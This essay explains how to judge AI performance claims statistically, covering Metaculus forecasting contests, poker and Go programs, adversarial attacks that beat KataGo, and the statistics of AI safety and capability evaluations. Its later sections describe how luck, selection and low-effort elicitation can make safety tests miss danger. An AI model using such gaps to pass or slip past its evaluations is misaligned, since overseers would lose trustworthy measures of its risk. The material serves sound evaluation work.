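Metaculus already runs something closer to that contest. Wilson (2026) describes the spring 2026 contest in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Each side's team forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

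For a question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of zero means a tie. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 65% instead of 80%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
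| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6 |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons and haven't done so since. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, but the spring result is better evidence of parity. Although the gap was larger in spring, scores varied less from question to question. The spring result's 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The summer interval runs from about −5.6 to 5.1 and would narrowly fail. With that margin, the bots could give the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the professionals and still count as equal. Metaculus didn't set a margin in advance, so neither result counts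 as a formal test.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the professionals don't answer. In the spring, the team was chosen on 198 scored questions and compared with the professionals on another 99. This removes most of the selection bias. If Wilson had picked the ten bots that did best on the comparison questions, their luck on those questions would have inflated the team's score and could have created a false tie.

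It may not remove all of it, because both sets of questions come from the same months, and a bot that guessed right about a war or an election could benefit in both. Nobody could have assembled this team before the season, whereas Metaculus chooses its professionals for their records in earlier contests and their clear explanations. Someone who wants forecasts today has to use last season's results to choose bots, and those bots may do somewhat worse.

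The rule can also exclude good bots, because it ranks them by total points, which favours those that answer more questions. FutureSearch's entry had one of the five best averages in the spring, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Its average may have been partly luck, so leaving it out was reasonable, but the bot team may not have been the strongest possible.

A small team of carefully chosen bots is now close to a team of professionals, but bots in general are not. In the summer, Wilson found that the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

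Individual results favour the humans more. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In the summer, only four did, although professionals took six of the top ten places. With 274 bots and ten professionals, a bot is more likely than a professional to come top by luck, so the four professionals who beat every bot did well. Averaging seems to have helped the bots. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

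The professionals also outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But counting wins is a poor way to judge probability forecasts. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening. On 95 out of 100 such questions, someone who says 1% will outscore someone who correctly says 5%, but they will do much worse on the other five. The average score includes those large losses, and by that measure the spring contest was nearly a tie.

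### Regression toward the mean in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a less controlled comparison, but it shows how much a forecaster's rank can change between seasons. Preseen's bot fell from third in the spring of 2026 to around fortieth partway through the summer, though it may not have become any worse at forecasting.

A forecaster who finishes near the top of a large field is usually both skilled and lucky. The skill should last into the next season, but the luck probably won't, so the next result is likely to be closer to average, an effect called regression toward the mean. If the correlation between scores in two seasons is r, a forecaster who finishes z standard deviations above average should expect to finish about r × z standard deviations above average next time.

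Suppose 1,000 people and bots enter, their scores follow a normal distribution, and r is 0.6. Third place is then about 2.75 standard deviations above average. The same forecaster should expect to score about 1.65 above average next season, enough for about fiftieth place. Preseen's drop is therefore roughly what we would expect from a strong bot that had a lucky spring. Its two bots also finished second and fifth among the 173 in Metaculus's spring bot tournament, which supports this reading.

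Regression toward the mean applies to humans as well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. That is far more than luck alone would produce, since even with only 200 entrants, a random top ten would include an average of 0.5 forecasters from the previous one. But the other six had fallen out of the top ten, so a single top-ten finish is weak evidence that a forecaster is among the ten best.

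The bots continued to do well over the summer, holding five of the top ten places on 20 August according to de Neufville, and one of them went on to win. In July, Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season. The win is evidence that bots had become better than those forecasters thought, but events with a 15% chance happen fairly often. The summer winner will probably place lower in the autumn Cup, which Metaculus says runs until 1 January 2027, even if bots as a group keep improving.

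### Will AI pull ahead?

Scott Alexander bases his case for AI in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mainly on the trend in scores. In July, he estimated that the best AI systems scored about 31 points on a Metaculus scale, and the top professionals 36. The systems had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, so he expected them to match the professionals in about six months and clearly lead within a year. By November, he had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

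AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected. In a February 2026 survey reported in Good Judgment's earlier post, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. By July, AI had roughly matched that score but hadn't clearly beaten it.

However, progress has been less steady than a straight line suggests. Metaculus's bot team did no better against professionals in mid-2025 than in 2024, then gained almost 19 points by spring 2026. It gained one more point from spring to summer. At 0.9 points a month, it should have gained about 3.6 over those four months, if the two Metaculus scales are comparable. The standard error of the one-point gain is about 3.7 points, so the result is consistent with both continued progress at that rate and no progress.

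The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In a passage quoted by Alexander, they argue that much of the error in such forecasts cannot be eliminated because the events are partly random, and that skilled humans are already close to the best possible accuracy.

The mathematics of the Brier score shows how this could happen. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

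p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Forecasters can reduce only the part of their expected Brier score that comes from the difference between their forecast and the true probability. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the experts say 75%. Their expected score is 0.1625, and a perfect forecaster's is 0.16. Detecting that gap of 0.0025 would take about 2,000 independent questions like this one. If experts are usually within five percentage points of the true probability, even a perfect AI could beat them only slightly, and we might not notice.

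Nobody knows how close experts are to the true probabilities. The ForecastBench results suggest that prediction markets haven't reached the limit of accuracy, since the superforecasters beat the market on 57 questions (p = 0.017). The superforecasters may have been near that limit themselves, but they can't have been if AI overtakes them by a wide margin on new questions.

Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is also narrower than the contests so far. It covers geopolitical events and applies particularly to teams of trained people with simple automated tools. ForecastBench includes many questions about economic and financial data, and Metaculus's spring contest included questions about Tesla deliveries and petrol prices. There, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although each group was small. A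 tie across all subjects could hide a human lead on geopolitics.

Both sides can therefore explain the current near-tie, but they disagree about what comes next. Alexander expects to have a good idea of who is right within a year and a decisive answer within two. If AI keeps gaining 0.9 points a month, it will gain about 11 points in a year, and a single Metaculus season should be enough to detect a lead that large. If the lead settles at 2 points, it would take about 650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if scores varied as little as they did in spring 2026. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than two years, and developers would probably replace the bots several times in that period.

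## Test whether the record holds against new opponents and conditions

In a game, unlike in election forecasting, an opponent can study the AI and look for moves it handles badly, so a record against one group of opponents may not hold against another. Some of researchers' best methods for removing luck from a score also come from games, mostly poker.

### Three poker matches

Between 2015 and 2019, the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues tested three programs against professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet any number of their chips. Claudico and Libratus played one opponent at a time, while Pluribus played in six-player games. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of each hand, and a player who always folded in the two-player game would lose 750 on this scale.

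| Match | Hands | Program's result | Standard error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | −92 | About 50 | "Statistical tie" |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | +147 | About 40 | Clear win |
| Pluribus against five professionals, 2019 | 10,000 | +48 | 25 | Narrow win |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, 2019 | 10,000 | +32 | 15 | Narrow win |

The standard errors for Claudico and Libratus are estimates based on the published significance levels.

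Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the match a "statistical tie". The 95% interval runs from Claudico slightly ahead to the professionals ahead by about 190, so the match was far from showing that the two sides were equal. Ganzfried (2015), who helped build Claudico, calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Communications of the ACM reports that the humans won and that Sandholm's team then scrapped the program and started again.

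Libratus won by much more. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* gives a p-value of 0.0002, which assumes that the hands were independent. The hands weren't entirely independent, because both sides changed their play during the 20 days. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* explains that the professionals studied together to find holes in the program's strategy, and that an algorithm patched the three most important holes each night. The win is more convincing because the professionals had time to adapt, but a version of Libratus without the nightly repairs might have done worse.

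### Removing luck from each hand

In the Claudico match, the organisers used duplicate deals. Two professionals in separate rooms played the same deals against the program with the hands swapped. Suppose one professional holds a pair of aces against Claudico's kings and wins $5,000, while the other holds the kings against Claudico's aces and loses $10,000. Claudico comes out $5,000 ahead because it won more with the aces than the professional did.

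The pairs' totals are therefore more informative than the individual ones. Bjorn Li won 529,033 chips and Li's partner, Dong Kim, won 70,491. Luck in the cards could explain much of that gap, but it largely cancels out in their combined total of 599,524.

Duplicate deals can't remove luck that arises after the deal, such as a bluff that comes at a bad moment. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that removes more of this luck. Before the match, researchers choose a formula that estimates how much each situation is worth to a player. After each random event, AIVAT compares the estimate for what happened with the average estimate for everything that could have happened, and subtracts the difference from the player's result.

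Suppose a player is equally likely to get a good card or a bad one, and wins 10 chips with the good card but loses 6 with the bad one. The true average is 2 chips a hand. If the researchers estimate that the good card is worth 7 chips and the bad card −7, AIVAT subtracts 7 from the result with the good card and adds 7 to the result with the bad one. The table shows what happens with better and worse estimates.

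| Estimated value of good and bad card | Corrected result, good card | Corrected result, bad card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| 7 and −7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and −3 | 7 | −3 | 2 |
| −3 and 3 | 13 | −9 | 2 |

The corrections average to zero over the known odds of the deal, so they don't bias the average result even when the estimates are backwards. Good estimates make individual results vary less, so fewer hands are needed.

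AIVAT treats the program's own random choices the same way. Suppose a program bluffs 25% of the time in some situation, and the formula gives 6 chips for bluffing and 2 for not bluffing. The average is 3, so AIVAT subtracts 3 chips after a bluff and adds 1 otherwise. These corrections also average zero. Finally, AIVAT averages over the other cards the program could have held. Opponents can't see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held different cards and made the same bets.

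In a simulation of a million two-player hands, Burch and colleagues used AIVAT to reduce the standard deviation from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program from a rival group, used AIVAT to get significant results from matches of only 3,000 hands against individual professionals. But greater precision doesn't make the opponents stronger. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents, unlike those of Libratus, did not specialise in the two-player game.

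### When the correction changes the winner

Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) gives its raw result as −70, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT adjusted this to +48, with a standard error of 25. Reaching that precision without AIVAT would have taken about 124,000 hands.

AIVAT's correction for luck turned Pluribus's loss into a win, so its size is worth checking. If the luck that AIVAT removed was unrelated to what remained, the standard error of the removed luck was √(88² − 25²), or about 84. The correction was 118, or 1.4 standard errors, so ordinary bad luck could make Pluribus lose chips while playing better than its opponents.

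The corrected result is still only moderately strong evidence. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to 97. The second experiment, in which one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, considerably strengthens the case, with a p-value of 0.014.

AIVAT is unbiased only if researchers choose the formula without looking at the hands it will score. To show what can otherwise go wrong, Kim and Sandholm fitted formulas to the published Pluribus hands. One formula made all 14 players appear to win by more than 2,000 a hand, which is impossible because the players can only win chips from each other. With other formulas, they could "prove," with tiny p-values, that any player they chose was a winner or a loser. They stress that the original Pluribus result was correct.

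Outsiders can't fully check the official result, however, because Pluribus's developers did not release its code, and AIVAT requires the probability of each choice the program could make. Using only the known odds of the cards, Kim and Sandholm got estimates between −98 and −22, with standard errors of 75 to 99. These estimates are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the official result.

Brown and Sandholm also argue that Pluribus's fairly steady results over the 12 days suggest that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. This is weak evidence. The standard error is about 35 for each half of the match, and so about 50 for the difference between the halves. For the match to have an 80% chance of revealing a decline, Pluribus's results would have had to fall by about 140, almost three times its average winnings.

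### Short matches and public games

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had a 10–1 record against two professionals by January 2019. If the games were independent, the 95% interval for its win rate against those two players runs from 59% to almost 100%. But the rules were a bigger problem than the number of games. In its ten wins, AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while the humans had to move a camera around. The humans also faced a different version of the program in each game, so they had little chance to learn from a defeat. AlphaStar's one loss came when a new version also had to use a camera, but a single game can't show that the camera caused the loss.

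Later in 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public ladder, with a camera view and tighter limits on how quickly it could act. It ranked above 99.8% of active human players. This record covered many more opponents under fairer rules, but it supported a more modest claim, since the remaining 0.2% included the world's best players. It also didn't test whether people could adapt to its play, because opponents didn't know when they were facing an AI.

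OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) lists two of the program's tests against humans, a match against the team OG and a public event called OpenAI Arena. OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, but a team only as good as OG would win both games a quarter of the time. The match also allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, so it couldn't show how the program would do in the full game.

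In the Arena, OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4% (95% interval about 99.2% to 99.6%). Most of these opponents were much weaker than the champions, OG, so the thousands of extra games provide little evidence about how a longer match against OG would go. The 42 losses were more informative because they showed that members of the public could find ways to win, and some teams won more than once.

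Brown and Sandholm wrote in their 2019 paper that people had learned to beat both the Dota and StarCraft programs as they gained experience against them. They suggest this may be because the developers' training methods did not guarantee a Nash equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy can't lose on average to any opponent, as long as the rules favour neither side. Real programs only approximate it, and a good match record doesn't show how close they are.

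### Average and worst-case performance

A program that does well against its usual opponents can lose badly to a new one. At the 2016 computer poker competition, less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three programs. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, then tested leading programs, including two of those three, against an opponent designed to exploit them. This opponent could look up how each program would play any hand, so it used the program's bets to work out how likely each possible pair of hidden cards was, and then chose its own best bet. The programs lost several big blinds per hand, far more than they would have lost by always folding.

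Their designers had saved computing time by treating similar cards as identical and preparing for only a few bet sizes. Claudico had the same weakness. In one hand it rounded a professional's bet down to a size it had prepared for, then acted as if it had put about 7,000 chips into the pot instead of nearly 10,000, and folded a hand it should have played. Libratus instead calculated a new response to unexpected bets in the later rounds. In a simplified poker game, small enough for researchers to calculate the worst possible opponent exactly, this method reduced the average loss to that opponent from 1.465 big blinds to 0.119.

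Go is too large for such a calculation, but researchers can train a program to look for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attacking program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also query KataGo's network to find out how KataGo would play in any position.

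The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

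Letting KataGo search for longer helped, but it still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other players have used the trick against several other strong Go programs.

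People had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019 without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, ever exploiting this weakness. Good players seldom have a reason to enter such positions, and programs that train against copies of themselves face opponents with the same weakness. Suppose a program mishandles a situation that arises in one ordinary game in 10,000. It has about a 90% chance of not encountering that situation in 1,000 test games, but an opponent who knows how to create it can do so in nearly every game. More ordinary games would give a better estimate of the program's average performance but reveal little about how it would do against this opponent.

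### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions like those in the attack. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the blind spot. New attackers beat all of these defences. The table gives some of the results, which aren't directly comparable because KataGo examined different numbers of positions per move.

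| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |

The program from the nine rounds had beaten nearly all the earlier attackers it trained against, so testing it only on those would have given a misleadingly good result. The new attacker used less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. Most of the successful attacks still involved capturing a ring of stones, in variations that a human could easily handle. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. That attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

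The defences made attacks harder. The first attacker trained to beat KataGo won 97% of its games, while a later one won 56% against the May 2024 version. But by mid-2024 none of the defences had made KataGo reliable against a new attacker.

Whether this undermines the claim that KataGo is superhuman depends on how KataGo is used. A player reviewing games needs good advice in ordinary positions, which KataGo gives better than any human. Someone betting on it against any opponent would need to know that an amateur could learn to beat it. Human champions have weaknesses too, but they would probably change their play after losing the same way a few times, while a fixed program will keep making the same mistake.

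### Language models at the poker table

Recent poker tests have mostly moved from specialist programs to general language models, and luck is again a problem. *Poker Arena* (2026) had seven models play 50 tournaments. Claude finished first in 14 and won 15,730 chips overall, with a 95% interval from 6,720 to 26,351. Kimi lost 12,558 chips, with a 95% interval from 6,693 to 18,206. The intervals for the other five models include zero, and the models in third through sixth place were too close to rank.

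Choosing the best of seven models doesn't explain Claude's result, which is about 3.1 standard errors above zero and has a p-value of about 0.013 after a Bonferroni correction for all seven. But the models won chips only from each other, so the result doesn't show how Claude would do against professionals. A model that is especially good at exploiting a weak player could also drop in the ranking if that player left the table.

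*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models play against copies of themselves and against other models. It sensibly counts each block of 100 hands as one observation instead of treating every hand as independent, since a model's play in one hand may depend on what happened in the last. The game logs are public, so other researchers can look for weaknesses that don't show up in the averages.

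### Four checks

1. **New opponents.** The test should include several strong opponents whom the developer didn't use in training or in choosing the final version. The results should be available for each opponent separately, because thousands of games against weak players can hide a poor record against strong ones.
2. **Changed rules.** Testers should try changes that a skilled human could handle, such as unusual bet sizes, a limited view of the map or a wider choice of characters. Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a drop in performance.
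3. **Opponents free to adapt.** Opponents need records of earlier games, time to study them and a reward for winning. The developer should either leave the system unchanged or report every repair, and the match should be long enough to detect a decline between its first and second halves.
4. **Average and worst case, stated separately.** The worst case should come with a description of how hard someone looked for it, including the attacker's access, computing power and number of games. If nobody looked, the developer should state that the worst case is unknown.

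For the KataGo version that Wang and colleagues attacked, the last check might produce this statement:

*With 4,096 positions examined per move, KataGo plays much better than the best human professionals in ordinary games. It lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to an opponent that could query its network and had trained with about 14% as much computing power.*

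## Apply the same tests to evaluations of AI risk

KataGo's weakness can make its users lose a game, but a similar gap in the testing of a language model could hide something much worse, such as the ability to run a cyberattack. Luck and selection tend to make a system look more impressive than it is when developers claim an ability. Developers hope that tests for dangerous abilities will find nothing, so in claims of safety the same effects tend to hide danger.

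Three questions need separate answers: whether the model can do harm, whether it will, and whether the test would have detected either. A model's refusal to write attack code, for example, is evidence about what it will do but not about what it can do. If the graders miss half of all harmful answers, their finding none is weaker evidence on both.

### What no failures in 300 tests rules out

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent tests. The usual standard error is √(0 × 1 / 300), or zero, which would wrongly suggest that the rate is certainly zero. Testers can instead look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. They solve

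(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound. With n clean tests, it is close to 3/n.

| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests. Over a million uses, it would fail about 1,000 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each failure causes, which could range from a rude reply to a working design for a weapon.

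The bound also assumes that graders notice every failure. Testers can check this by planting known failures among the answers, much as Gencay planted a cheating strategy to test a trading system. If graders catch only a fraction s of the failures, testers must divide the bound by s. A grader that caught 64% of failures, as Alur and colleagues' leak checker did with known leaks, would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

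### Thirty scenarios in ten wordings each

Safety tests often contain many versions of the same request. If the 300 prompts are 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the test has only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, each scenario counts as about 1.8 independent tests, and the bound is roughly 5%.

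When some failures do occur, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. It adds a term for questions in the same group:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. It is larger when answers in the same group are wrong together.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, made from 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each. The model misbehaves on every wording of two scenarios, for a total of 40 prompts. The ordinary standard error is 0.6 percentage points, and the clustered one is 2.8 points. With so few failing scenarios, an exact interval for 2 out of 50 is better than one based on either standard error. It runs from 0.5% to 14%, while the ordinary formula gives 2.8% to 5.2%.

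The size of the correction varies a lot. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, a test that asks the same maths questions in several languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test. The formula gives no useful correction for a clean record, because when every score is the same, every deviation is zero, and so is the clustered standard error. Testers then have to judge how many of their prompts are really different.

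Resampling can also account for groups. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, randomly resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

Testing both versions of a model on the same prompts makes it easier to tell whether the new one is safer. Suppose the old version misbehaves on 40 of 1,000 independent prompts and the new one on 30. A test that treats the results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.22. But if the new version fixed 12 failures and introduced two, McNemar's test, which compares the results prompt by prompt, gives 0.013. The improvement is probably real, and the testers can also investigate the two new failures, which they couldn't have identified from the averages.

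Miller also warns against making scores less noisy by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. This matters even more for safety tests, because at a temperature of zero the model always picks its most likely next word, so a harmful one-word answer with a 2% probability would never appear. For one-word answers, testers can instead read the probability directly from the model, without running hundreds of trials.

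### The cleanest of 20 versions

A developer who tests several versions and releases the one with the fewest failures will usually have picked one that was lucky in testing. As with trading strategies, the lowest measured failure rate among 20 equally safe versions is, on average, about 1.9 standard errors below their true rate. If they all misbehave 5% of the time and each is tested on its own 400 prompts, the best-scoring version will appear to misbehave only about 3% of the time.

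A clean test record also gives a weaker bound on a version's failure rate if the developer selected the version for that record. A version that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If there are 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take about 600 tests per version. Alternatively, the developer can choose a version and then test it on prompts that weren't used to choose or fix it.

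Outsiders may also see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. That reason is plausible, and the redacted evidence need not be more alarming than the rest. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement of that evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

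Corrections for multiple testing need more care when the results are alarms. Suppose testers look for 100 kinds of misbehaviour, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each and an 80% chance of detecting a real problem of a given size. A Bonferroni correction would nearly eliminate false alarms, but it would cut the chance of detecting the real problem to about 21%. If the testers instead repeat every test that raises an alarm, using new prompts, an average of only 0.25 false alarms will recur, and they will have a 64% chance of detecting the real problem both times. The possibility that a trading record is due to luck is a reason not to invest, but the same doubt about an alarm is a reason to test again.

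### Once in 100 tries, or every time

For dangerous abilities, the best of many tries is often the right measure. If a model solves a task in 2% of independent tries, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once is 18% in ten tries and 87% in a hundred. Reporting only the 2% would understate the danger from someone who can easily try again and recognise a success. A claim that the model "can solve the task" would be hard to interpret without the number of tries.

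The calculation applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks can mislead. A model could average 2% on 50 tasks by always solving one and never solving the others, in which case more tries wouldn't help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a more mixed result for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

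METR usually runs each task six times. If a model fails all six runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 39%, so the model may sometimes be able to do the task.

Safe behaviour has to meet the opposite standard, because a single failure can cause harm. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent uses without a failure.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped in families of four similar questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, the same five averaged 85.8% (from 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18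 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 answers in a family right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

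Each family of questions grew from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Choosing questions this way biases an estimate of average performance, but it is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. The results don't measure harmful behaviour directly, but they show that a model can have a single-try score close to 100% and still often answer inconsistently.

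### TasteVal: can AI choose experiments better than experts?

Some safety debates depend on whether AI can do AI research, because AI that improves itself could advance faster than people can make it safe. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them, which is one part of this ability.

The evaluation used eight research tasks, written from scratch and kept private so that no model could have seen the answers. They covered topics such as selecting training data and making models resistant to hostile prompts. Each task had to be realistic, have a continuous score, and leave plenty of room to improve on an expert's result. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate AI system coded and ran them. That system was the same in every run. Each run had 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip used to train AI.

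To set a human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They used the same coding system as the models but did not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

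The main measure is how much less computing time a model needs to reach the expert's score. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 gets a 2. The table also gives final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Model and reasoning effort | Efficiency (experts = 1) | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
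| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, low | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.93 | 0.92 |

"2.3 times as efficient as the experts" and "14% better than the experts" are both fair descriptions of Opus 5.5's result. The choice of measure matters even more for the trend, because efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

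The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's efficiency can differ enormously between tasks. Resampling so few tasks also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Opus 5.5 refused one task and completed the other seven. A rough correction for a sample of seven uses 2.45 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, which widens the model's interval to about 1.0 to 5.3. The comparison between models is more reliable than these intervals suggest, because all the models faced nearly the same tasks. For the same reason, Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's result.

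The intervals also treat the experts' results as fixed, so they show how Opus 5.5 might compare with these attempts on other tasks, but not how it would compare with other experts. However, the comparison favours the humans, because it sets the best expert result on each task against the models' averages over six runs. There were three experts per task on average, and the best of three equally skilled people will typically score about 0.85 standard deviations above their average.

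Anyone selling Opus 5.5 as a better researcher than the experts should have to show that the claim holds even at the lower end of the interval. The model's lead has a two-sided p-value of about 0.014 when tested alone, but nearly 0.06 after correcting for just the four models in the table. A fourfold advantage is also consistent with the data, so people deciding whether the model could dangerously speed up AI research should take the upper end seriously.

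Results also depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. Opus 5.0 was clearly less efficient than the experts at low reasoning effort, but probably at least as efficient at maximum effort. On six of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also made it think for longer between experiments, which raised its efficiency by a further 38%, although the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% rise. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could get one by testing the model at low effort. Even at maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost about $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could run it 32 times for the same money and keep the best result.

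Jaffe and Sherburn counted the task that Opus 5.5 refused as missing data rather than as a zero. This is right for a test of ability, because a refusal doesn't show that the model can't do the task. Comparing everyone on the same seven tasks barely changes the result, from 2.30 to 2.25.

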